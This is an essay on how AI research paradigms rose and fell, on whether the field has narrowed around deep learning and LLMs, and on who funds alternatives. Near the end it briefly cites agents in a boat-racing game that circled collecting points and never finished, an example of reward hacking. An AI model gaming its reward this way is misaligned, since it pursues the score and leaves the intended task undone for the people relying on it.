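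Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people read Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as a refutation of neural networks in general because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own funding and authority. This seems right about the proofs, since Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in 1970 that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the one-layer version typical. The critics were also motivated partly by the belief that neural network projects were wasting money. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), Papert retells the affair as a fairy tale, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White so that her sister can keep DARPA's funds.

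Rosenblatt might not have succeeded even with a bigger grant. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for his funding at ONR, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless because the means of building a useful one did not yet exist.

### From logic to expert systems to statistics

Early symbolic programs worked in "toy worlds", such as board games or a few simulated blocks, but failed outside them. By the early 1970s sponsors had lost patience. The US National Research Council had cut funding for machine translation in 1966, DARPA abruptly ended a speech recognition programme, and a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973 helped to stop public funding in Britain. This was the first "AI winter", a period when funders and companies withdraw from the field. It halted work on neural networks as well as on symbolic AI, so funders did not shift their money to the rival method when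 the leading one failed.

The next leading method came from inside symbolic AI. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of two of its founders, told them in 1967 that they were working on toy problems and should solve real ones. His answer was the expert system, which stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and uses a separate program to decide when to apply them. MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed blood infections, had 600 rules. ARPA kept paying for this work, and by the 1980s computers had enough memory for much larger collections of knowledge.

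Expert systems became harder to improve as they grew. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a computing magazine, is a fair starting point for the technical history.

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* blames a "knowledge engineering bottleneck", in which experts found it hard to state what they knew, and rules that made sense separately often gave bad results together. A system with 600 rules has about 180,000 pairs that could conflict, and one with 6,000 has about 18 million. Customers also had to buy expensive workstations built for LISP, the main AI programming language, while ordinary computers were getting cheaper. The market collapsed in the late 1980s, and a second AI winter followed.

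Statistical machine learning, which finds rules or formulas in data, became AI's leading method in the 1990s. It had developed partly to fix a problem with expert systems, because a program that learned rules from examples would not need an expert to dictate them. The 1987 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) grouped machine learning papers with those on acquiring knowledge from experts. This fits Kuhn's claim that work inside a tradition shows where the tradition is failing. Funders in those years preferred specific applications, such as image understanding, and the spread of databases and the internet supplied the data.

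The new methods also had a bottleneck, because people had to choose the features a program learned from. Computer vision researchers, for instance, spent years designing ways to detect edges and corners, which programs then used as features.

### Deep learning's long wait

A group of psychologists, physicists and computer scientists outside mainstream AI revived neural networks in the 1980s. In 1986 members of the group popularised backpropagation, which solves the training problem that Rosenblatt had been unable to solve. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight in each layer contributed to the error, then changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. At AT&T's Bell Labs, Yann LeCun used backpropagation to train a network on 9,298 handwritten zip code digits, and banks later used his approach to read cheques.

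Most researchers then lost interest in neural networks again. The support-vector machine, introduced in 1992, worked very well on small datasets. Its training problem is convex, which guarantees that a search that always moves downhill ends at the best solution, while a neural network's training can stop at a worse one. According to Cardon and colleagues, institutional support for neural networks was very rare from 1995 to 2007, and the small group around LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio depended on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One computer vision researcher recalled that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work. When a leading conference rejected its papers in 2007, the group held its own meeting nearby.

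The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a deep network, now known as AlexNet, that they had trained on graphics processors. The same researcher remembered error rates of 27.0% to 27.7% for the three best conventional entries and 17% for AlexNet. If the figures are roughly right, the conventional methods still worked, but their developers had little left to gain from tuning them.

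These recollections come from a few anonymous interviews with French researchers, some of whom took part in the revival and had reason to remember their opponents as narrow-minded. The opponents' position was also reasonable, because LeCun's ten-layer networks apparently did no better than simpler methods on small datasets. A researcher in 2000 who followed the evidence would have chosen the support-vector machine.

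### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes the wait to the available hardware and software. She says that an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the chips and software of the time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Training them consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which involves many simple calculations that can run at the same time. An ordinary processor works through instructions in sequence and must repeatedly fetch data from memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for video games and animation, do many such calculations at once.

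The time between the invention of backpropagation and AlexNet depends on who gets credit for the invention. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, while Cardon and colleagues list versions from 1970, 1974 and 1985 before the well-known paper of 1986. AlexNet came 49 years after the earliest of these dates and 26 years after the method became widely known.

In 2009, researchers reported that GPUs could train a neural network up to 70 times faster. According to Hooker, the performance of ordinary processors rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, doubling every three years. At that rate, a 70-fold improvement would have taken about 18 years. A rich company could instead use many ordinary processors at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two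 cores and four GPUs. So GPUs mattered most to people with small budgets, who included nearly everyone still working on neural networks.

Software also helped decide the outcome. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. Several teams built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most were better suited to logic programming, and the promising neural network chips failed because they had too few customers.

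If hardware was the main obstacle, the field lost less by neglecting neural networks than the long gap suggests. Another thousand researchers in 1995 would still have had slow computers, though they might have created enough demand for better chips. Data complicates Hooker's account, because ImageNet arrived at about the same time as GPU training, and its 2012 contest had about 130 times as many training examples as LeCun's zip code set. We can't tell from this history how well deep learning would have done with only GPUs or only the larger dataset.

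Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best recent example is the capsule network, a design for recognising objects from different angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other chips made for multiplying tables of numbers. This shows that specialised chips make the design hard to test, but not that it would have succeeded on other hardware.

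*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also help create a market for those chips. This is difficult for an unproven method. Hooker reports that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a fashionable class of models also gets more tuning, which improves its results and makes it look inherently better. AlexNet overcame the disadvantage of belonging to a less fashionable class, but it needed a lead of about ten percentage points to do so.

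### The transformer

The most recent change was much quicker. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and within a few years it had replaced the LSTM as the standard network for language. LSTMs were still improving, but they process text one piece at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle during training. A transformer compares every piece of a text with every other. A text of 1,000 pieces takes a million comparisons, and one twice as long takes four times as many, but a GPU can do many of them at once.

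The transformer never went through a period of neglect. A large company funded it from the start, and it ran on the chips and software that deep learning already used. This suggests that the AI field easily adopts a new method that fits its existing equipment, but it gives much less reason to expect easy adoption of methods that don't fit. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it, even if those alternatives would be better in the long run.

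### Is the present boom like the expert systems boom?

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the enthusiasm for LLMs with that for expert systems in the 1980s.

| | Expert systems | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI papers naming the method in their titles | 8 in 1980, 9 in 1982 | 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024, 264 in 2025 |
| Investment | about $1 billion in 1985 | over $252 billion in 2024, for all corporate AI |
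| Source of knowledge | experts, rule by rule | text from the internet |
| Specialised hardware | small numbers of machines, mostly for research labs | chips from some of the world's richest companies |

The title counts show how suddenly LLMs took over, but they are a poor measure of the two booms' relative size, because early AAAI conferences were much smaller and many papers on expert systems didn't use the term in their titles. The investment figures are also hard to compare because they cover different things.

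Senator's comparison works best for companies' attempts to use the technology. Expert systems often solved a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time, so automating it didn't make doctors much more productive. He cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The cause may be similar. Expert systems eventually became features of databases and other ordinary software, and he hopes that LLMs will likewise become one tool among many.

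The comparison is weaker on hardware and on the reasons for decline. LISP machines lost to general-purpose computers, which had many more customers, whereas the chips for LLMs now have the mass market. Expert systems became harder to maintain as rules were added, while LLM developers can still improve their models fairly predictably by spending more. Senator mentions that GPT-5 made people more sceptical of scaling, but model capabilities, as tracked by Epoch AI, kept rising at about the same pace for at least ten months after its release.

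He describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet expectations and funding dries up. In realism, the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can do. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. Disillusionment would not necessarily help the alternatives to LLMs. After the expert systems bust, researchers avoided the term "AI" in their proposals because funders had turned against the whole field. But Cardon and colleagues report that cheaper computers in the 1980s let excluded groups work without the big grants, and that the failure of expert systems weakened the leading universities' control over what counted as AI.

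### The methods nobody remembers

Deep learning shows that a neglected method can come to lead the field, but it is the only one of these successors that spent decades out of favour. People who cite it as a reason to fund neglected methods are also choosing their example after seeing the result. If a field neglects 100 methods and two of them eventually lead it, someone who looks only at those two may conclude that neglected methods tend to succeed, even though the other 98 failed.

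This is survivorship bias, and it hides many past AI methods. Case-based reasoning, which solves a problem by adapting the solution to a similar one, dominated the AAAI conference in 1990 and is now rarely mentioned. According to Cardon and colleagues, everyone in AI admired Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as formal statements, but no one used it. Both received plenty of attention, so they also show that a method's popularity at the time is a poor guide to whether it will last.

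Funders see many failed projects that historians leave out. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research for decades, told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers say they would have succeeded with one more year or "just one more million dollars". Rosenblatt's supporters could have said the same, but so could the supporters of many projects that deserved to end. The neural networks that succeeded in 2012 also differed somewhat from those that lost out in 1969, since they depended on backpropagation, far more data and chips that Rosenblatt couldn't have bought.

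Alternative methods can be worth supporting even if few of them succeed. If keeping each of 100 methods alive takes one unit of resources, and two of them succeed and produce 200 units of benefit each, the field uses 100 units and gets 400. The history of deep learning suggests that a successful method can be very valuable, but we can't tell from it how many unsuccessful methods a field would have to support to get one. Some methods that seem to have failed may also have done so only because suitable hardware never arrived.

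A fairer estimate would start from a list of approaches made before anyone knew which would succeed. For example, researchers presented a wide range of approaches at three conferences on self-organising systems between 1959 and 1962, and a historian could trace what became of each one.

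## Has AI research become narrower?

Deep learning has a much larger share of AI papers than it had in 2012, but this doesn't necessarily mean the field has narrowed. Researchers can apply one method to a growing range of problems, and other methods can keep as many researchers as before while the field grows. The most detailed study of AI's topics found that their diversity rose for about five years after 2012 and then levelled off, but the study ends in 2020, before LLMs came to dominate much of the field. Newer counts show how fast LLMs spread, but they aren't good enough to show whether AI research as a whole has become narrower.

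### Measuring the diversity of topics

Klinger and colleagues looked for AI papers among the 1.84 million articles posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. They took about 89,000 articles filed under four AI categories, found terms that were unusually common in them, and added articles from other categories that used those terms heavily. AI papers made up 20% of everything posted in the first half of 2020, and 60% of the AI papers they identified appeared after 2018.

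An algorithm then sorted the words in the abstracts into topics by finding which ones tend to occur together. One topic covered Gaussian processes (a statistical method), another recommendation systems, and another epidemics. The team discarded 193 of the 750 topics, mostly because these consisted of general academic phrases, and recorded how much of each paper belonged to each remaining topic.

They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from each other, regardless of how many papers each one has. Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two:

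$$D = \sum_{i<j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of two topics, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely occur in the same paper.

In a hypothetical field with three topics, image recognition and video analysis are close together, at a distance of 0.2, and theorem proving is 0.9 from both. The balance column below gives the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics.

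| Shares of the three topics | Balance | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.59 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 0.51 | 1.1 | 0.06 |

As theorem proving shrinks, Rao-Stirling diversity falls by almost three quarters, because the field is losing its most unusual topic. Weitzman diversity doesn't change until no papers on theorem proving are left. It therefore measures whether anyone still works on an idea, while the other two measures reflect how much attention the idea gets.

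In the real data, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly, then also levelled off. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis using a different way of finding AI papers, a different topic algorithm, and equal samples of 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. They generally found the same rise in the mid-2010s followed by stagnation, and in some versions a decline.

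"Narrowing" is a strong word for this pattern, because a field whose diversity rises for five years and then stays flat for three is still more diverse than when it started. Klinger and colleagues also rescaled each series by its own average and spread, so their graphs show when diversity changed but not whether the change was large. The plateau is still a little surprising, since one might expect such a fast-growing field to keep adding topics.

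### One method, many topics

Diversity began to rise just as deep learning took off, probably because people were applying it to many new problems. This rise doesn't rule out a narrowing of methods. Suppose a field uses the same ten methods on each of ten problems. If everyone switches to one of those methods, the field loses the other nine, but its problems stay as diverse as before.

Klinger and colleagues' measures would pick up part of that loss, because some of their topics are methods, such as recurrent neural networks and particle swarm optimisation (a search method inspired by flocks of birds). But the measures mix methods with applications, so new applications of deep learning can hide the disappearance of a rival method. Topics typical of computer vision and language processing did gain share, while those associated with symbolic AI lost it.

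Changes in how people write can also look like changes in what they study. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much papers in the same field differ. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become more alike after 2022, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of this trend, so the papers had become more similar partly in format. AI papers have stock phrases too, so a small change in a diversity index needs this kind of check before anyone treats it as a change in research.

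### Are companies narrower than universities?

Companies account for about 10% of participation in AI research on arXiv, ten times their share in other subjects. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers that involved a company and 1,000 that didn't, all from after 2015. Equal sample sizes mattered because a larger collection tends to contain more topics. The company papers were less diverse on every version of all three measures.

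Companies did relatively more work on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising, and software that makes good use of graphics processors. Universities did relatively more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics, and on some methods outside deep learning.

There is less evidence that a typical company's research is narrower than that of a university of similar size. Klinger and colleagues examined 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, using data from 2018 to 2020, and adjusted for the year and the number of papers. They estimated the difference between companies and other organisations in 18 ways. Companies came out narrower in 15 of them, but only five estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level, and all five come from just one of the three groups of settings. The published table marks all 18 as significant at the 10% level or better, which can't be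 right because several are smaller than their standard errors.

Half of the 18 estimates also include a separate adjustment for each organisation. No organisation in the data changes between company and non-company, so these adjustments can absorb the difference the study is meant to measure. Only two of the other nine estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level. The comparison of pooled papers is more convincing, but it describes company research as a whole, which a few very large companies could dominate.

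Some famous universities also seem to do a narrow range of research. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, along with Google and Microsoft, were among the organisations with the least diverse research for the amount they published, though the margins of error are wide. These universities also collaborate a lot with companies.

If companies narrowed AI research, they probably did so by influencing other researchers, because they published too small a share of the papers to narrow the field alone. The 15 most active companies took part in around 25% of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and in slightly under 20% in early 2020. Papers with a company author had 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. After adjusting for year, topic and the number of institutions involved, they still had about twice as many. Klinger and colleagues suggest that companies may steer other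 researchers towards deep learning through this influence, but they call this speculation and did not test whether researchers changed topic after citing or working with a company.

### Counting methods

For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches. They estimated how quickly new papers on each approach appeared. They also interviewed 45 people, including academics, company researchers and the government officials who introduced benchmarks to AI.

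Before 2013, researchers used several competing methods, whose popularity rose and fell. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, which people can inspect fairly easily, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s. Support-vector machines followed in the mid-1990s, and more flexible Bayesian models in the 2000s. In 2013, the publication rate for neural networks rose sharply, while the rates for the other methods stayed roughly level.

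Koch and Peterson say that deep learning grew at the expense of other research, but their graph doesn't quite show that. They explain in a footnote that in a rapidly growing field, a constant number of papers amounts to a decline in relevance. But a falling share has different consequences from a falling number. If a field grows from 1,000 people to 10,000 and a method keeps its 200 researchers, its share drops from 20% to 2%, yet they can still run all the experiments they ran before.

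Those 200 people may be enough if the method's success depends only on how many people work on it. But if popular methods attract more users, the 200 would have to compete for students and persuade reviewers who have never used their method.

### How benchmarks favour the leading method

Koch and Peterson attribute much of the concentration to benchmarks. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed that research teams compete for funding by testing their programs on unseen data. The team with the best score would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical speech recogniser narrowly beat a rule-based one. The statistical recogniser won easily the next year, when five more teams took part.

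Over time, a record score became more or less necessary for publication at the main machine learning venues. The safest way to get one is to improve the best existing system slightly. If that system is right 90.0% of the time, a tweak that raises this to 90.3% sets a record, while a new method that is right 80% of the time at first doesn't, even if several years of work would bring it to 95%.

Benchmarks also narrow what counts as better. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves as a program gets more training examples. Suppose one method reaches 85% accuracy with 1,000 examples and 88% with a million, while another goes from 70% to 95%. A learning curve shows that the first is much better when data are scarce, but a table of final scores shows only that it scored lower. Koch and Peterson report that such tables have largely replaced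 learning curves, which removed one reason to develop methods that need little data.

Some of the pressure on researchers comes from researchers themselves. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025), a commentary on benchmark culture, describes how speech researchers who had resented funders grading them were soon testing their own systems as often as they could. The linguist Mark Liberman called this cycle of testing "addictive". Campolo also argues that benchmarks let researchers set theoretical disputes aside, because the score determines who is ahead. When systems approach the maximum score, people usually build a harder benchmark and continue as before.

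But benchmarks can also help a new method win. The statistical speech recogniser was the outsider in 1987, and neural networks were outsiders at the ImageNet contest in 2012. In both cases, people who might have dismissed the idea on theoretical grounds were persuaded by a clear score. Benchmarks alone also don't make a field settle on one method, since they had existed for about 25 years before deep learning took over, and several methods coexisted during most of that time.

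Researchers seem to stay with the leading method when it keeps improving as people spend more on it. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the easiest path was to add data and computing power. The improvement may shrink, he said, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. François Chollet, a prominent developer of deep learning software, told them he thought returns to scaling had been diminishing for years. But he expected people to try new directions only when the current one stopped producing gains, and a few billion dollars could always buy a little more improvement.

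Koch and Peterson's later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that benchmarks and large neural networks reinforce each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which these networks excel. The networks are also very hard to understand, so reviewers struggle to judge them in other ways and rely more on benchmarks. If this is right, it would be difficult to add theory or explainability to the reviewing criteria while nearly everyone submits models that nobody can explain.

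### Fewer datasets and fewer comparisons

Research has also become concentrated on fewer benchmark datasets. In a 2021 study, Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster examined about 130 research communities, each working on a particular task. Koch said in a 2022 interview for AIhub, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, that most of these communities relied on a few datasets and that this concentration had increased since 2015. Datasets created by about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all usage.

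Many communities also preferred datasets that other people had made for a different task. Good datasets are expensive to create, but Koch suggests that researchers may also choose a famous dataset over one they know is more suitable, because reviewers will recognise it. Language researchers created more of their own datasets and borrowed less than the other groups. The study measured only how people used datasets, and Koch says it doesn't establish whether the concentration distorted scientific progress.

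Researchers can also stop comparing the leading method with anything else. In *The Case for Compact AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Menzies complains that only 5% of the hundreds of studies in a review of LLMs for software engineering considered an alternative. In one of his examples, an older and much simpler method estimated the effort needed for software projects more accurately than large AI models and ran 100 times faster.

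The 5% figure suggests that papers about LLMs rarely test whether an LLM is needed. It doesn't show how many software engineering researchers work on something else, because the review covered only papers about LLMs. The missing comparison is easy to add, since running a simple method alongside an LLM takes much less effort than inventing a new method. Menzies has a tool of his own to promote, but that doesn't affect the case for making the comparison.

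### Did concentration help AI to advance?

Koch and Peterson present their history as a challenge to the idea that science needs free exploration. In the decades when leading AI researchers had large grants with few conditions, they couldn't agree on what counted as progress. AI advanced fastest after outsiders chose its problems and reduced success to a score.

The timing is consistent with benchmarks having caused the progress, but faster computers and larger datasets arrived in the same period, and Koch and Peterson themselves say that deep learning won because it made unusually good use of both. A field with looser standards might also have advanced quickly with the same computers and data. Koch and Peterson's history does show, more modestly, that a field can make enormous progress even when its researchers aren't free to choose their goals.

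In a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks made use of ideas that had survived without their help. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* borrows the biological term "exaptation", for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became useful for another. Small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors, for instance, became part of the ear. Lotfi and colleagues think research ideas often find new uses in the same way, and that benchmarks remove ideas before anyone finds the later use.

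One of their examples is neural machine translation. Researchers had tried it by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years because they were better engineered and scored higher. As with neural networks in general, though, slow computers and small datasets may explain most of the delay.

A benchmark-driven field can still publish a promising idea without a record score. In 2014 researchers introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They did not claim that their images were better than those from existing methods, and one reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

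Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can point to a specific innovation that was lost. They cite Klinger and colleagues as evidence that research has narrowed, and add no new measurements. Their most practical suggestion is for conferences to rank papers separately by several criteria, such as novelty and benchmark performance, and accept the best papers from each ranking. That would give researchers with new methods but mediocre benchmark results somewhere to publish, and a conference could try it on part of its programme before changing the rest.

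### What has happened since 2020?

In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 for 90 keywords related to LLMs. In the table below, ACL and EMNLP are leading conferences on language processing, and ICLR covers machine learning more broadly. The arXiv figures cover four computer science categories close to LLM research.

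| Source | Papers with an LLM keyword, 2022 | Papers with an LLM keyword, 2024 | Other papers, 2022 | Other papers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL and EMNLP | 814 (34%) | 3,327 (79%) | 1,590 | 862 |
| ICLR | 143 (13%) | 674 (30%) | 951 | 1,586 |
| arXiv | 5,726 (11%) | 27,700 (32%) | 46,916 | 57,945 |

The share of non-LLM papers fell everywhere, but their number fell only at the language conferences, ACL and EMNLP, where it dropped by 46%. On arXiv it rose by 24% in two years, and at ICLR by 67%. LLM papers may therefore have replaced other work in language research, while elsewhere they mostly added to it.

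Even the drop at the language conferences may overstate how much work researchers gave up. The number of other papers there rose to 2,086 in 2023, then fell to 862 in 2024. Few research programmes end that suddenly, so some authors were probably describing similar work in new terms. The keyword list is also broad and includes phrases that predate LLMs, such as "commonsense reasoning". Language researchers are also taking their papers to general machine learning conferences, according to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), which covers 63,000 papers on language topics.

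A narrower definition gives a much lower share. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used a program to extract the main keywords of 80,814 papers from five major conferences. The phrase "language model" appeared in the keywords of fewer than 340 papers a year through 2022, 944 in 2023, and 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's 19,800 papers. Meanwhile, the number of papers without the phrase nearly doubled, from about 8,500 in 2022 to 16,080 in 2025.

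Diffusion models, which learn to create images by removing noise step by step, also spread suddenly, as LLMs did. Papers on them rose from about 128 in 2022 to about 2,101 in 2025. Since both methods are kinds of deep learning, their growth counts as diversity only if the paradigm is the LLM rather than deep learning as a whole.

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted 150 topics into 45 that were roughly rising, 71 that were stable and 34 that were declining, and suggested that deep learning was overshadowing other subjects. These counts can't show whether diversity fell, because that depends on how large the topics are and how much they differ. The study also found that journals give more space to fuzzy logic and expert systems than conferences do, so counts based only on conferences will miss some of the work outside deep learning.

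A topic can also decline because the research succeeded. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that work on neural machine translation was flat or declining between 2020 and 2025, and describes this as consistent with a mature subject. If a general-purpose model translates well, fewer people need to build specialized translation systems. The field then covers fewer topics, and perhaps uses fewer methods, even though it hasn't neglected the problem.

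These recent counts measure how often LLMs appear in papers, but not how evenly the remaining work is spread or how different its methods are, so they don't adequately update Klinger and colleagues' study. A better study would repeat the diversity measures on papers published after 2020, label methods separately from problems, and report numbers of papers as well as shares. It would also have to separate papers that develop a method from those that only use it, since a biologist who uses an LLM to sort abstracts hasn't chosen it over a rival approach to AI.

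Even that study would count papers, which are a poor measure of effort. One researcher's small experiment may produce a paper, while a company may spend $100 million training a model and publish little about how. If the largest projects use the leading method, as the interviews with company researchers suggest, the field's spending is more concentrated on that method than its publications are.

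## Who pays for the alternatives to large language models?

Most of the new money for alternatives to LLMs comes from private investors, who have put tens of billions of dollars into neolabs since 2024. Some neolabs are developing methods that differ a lot from LLMs, while others build LLMs. Neolabs' funding is large by university research standards, but small compared with what the biggest technology companies spend on data centres.

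### Money and people

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Google about $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta about $140 billion. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

Most of the money goes on chips and data centres, and much of that equipment serves paying customers. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, and that Google cannot meet demand for its data centres. The $730 billion is therefore not all spending on LLM research.

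Companies also employ most of the people who could work on alternatives. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, which Eastwood summarises in *Study*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70% of people with a doctorate in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Industry hiring had risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of university research faculty had hardly changed. Companies' models were on average 29 times as large as universities', and the largest models of any given year came from industry 96% of the time.

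Thompson contrasts AI with drug development, where universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to companies. He says AI work is harder to divide this way, because anyone adding to ChatGPT has to build on the entire model. This is a serious obstacle for academics who want to improve the leading systems. It matters less for academics trying a different method, because a first test can be small, unless the method's advantage appears only at a large scale.

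### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li distinguishes three kinds, according to the news agency AP. Renderers produce realistic-looking scenes, simulators get the physical structure right so that robots can train in them, and planners predict what a robot should do next. Renderers are the easiest to sell today. Li's company, World Labs, raised $1 billion in 2026, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer. World Labs has acknowledged that its interactive video model and Google's Genie 3 show only "what a viewer would see, not what is".

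Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which wants to build systems that plan. His approach is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder, $f$, turns a piece of video $x$ into a short list of numbers that keeps the gist of it, and does the same for a later piece $y$. A second network, $g$, tries to predict the later list from the earlier one. In its simplest form, training reduces the error

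$$\lVert g(f(x)) - f(y) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the video shows a car passing a tree on a windy day. A model that predicts pixels is penalised for every leaf it puts in the wrong place, whereas a JEPA encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the car. An encoder that gave every video the same list of numbers would have zero error, so developers have to add something to the training that keeps the lists different.

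For planning, $g$ also takes a proposed action as input. The system can then compare many action sequences and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A robot using V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former colleagues at Meta helped to build, moved unfamiliar objects on command. When AMI Labs was a month old and had 12 employees, it raised over $1 billion from investors including Jeff Bezos, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*.

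LLMs may already contain world models of a sort. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. Another team trained transformers that predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the networks' internal map of the city contained impossible routes. These experiments, both described in *Transformer*, leave it unclear how much a separate world model would add.

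World models also need data that is hard to get, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so if the comparison is right, these companies need to run a far larger experiment before anyone can judge the method.

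### Reinforcement learning without human data

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026, and wants to build systems that learn entirely from experience. A classic algorithm of this kind, temporal difference learning, keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how good each situation $s$ is and corrects it after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

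Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is the weight given to the future, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, makes a move, and then estimates it at 70%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and no reward until the game ends, it raises its first estimate to 52%. It can improve this way over millions of games without seeing a human play.

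Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product. His best-known evidence for learning by trial and error is AlphaZero, which beat the chess program Stockfish without training on any human games. LLM developers also use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to a network that has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, while Silver wants trial and error to produce the intelligence from the start.

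Most tasks outside games have no measure of success as clear as winning at chess, and a badly chosen reward can teach a system the wrong thing. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that systems trained on human writing may be easier to make safe than systems that learn only from their own experience. If he is right, the field could have a good reason to be cautious about learning from experience alone, even if it works.

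### Learning from less data

Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation want to train models on far less data. Flapping Airplanes estimates that humans are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. By that estimate, to match a model trained on 10 trillion words, a person would need 10 million to 100 million, roughly as many as a child might hear while growing up.

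In the scaling law, the part of the error that depends on the amount of data is $B/D^{\beta}$. With Besiroglu and colleagues' value of $\beta = 0.366$, using a hundredth of the data with existing methods makes that part about 5.4 times as large. Core Automation hopes to use 100 times less data without this increase in error. Flapping Airplanes is considering new loss functions, which would change what training minimises, and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts nearly every neural network's parameters. These changes would be a bigger break with deep learning than a world model, although the company might also find a modest improvement that LLM developers could adopt.

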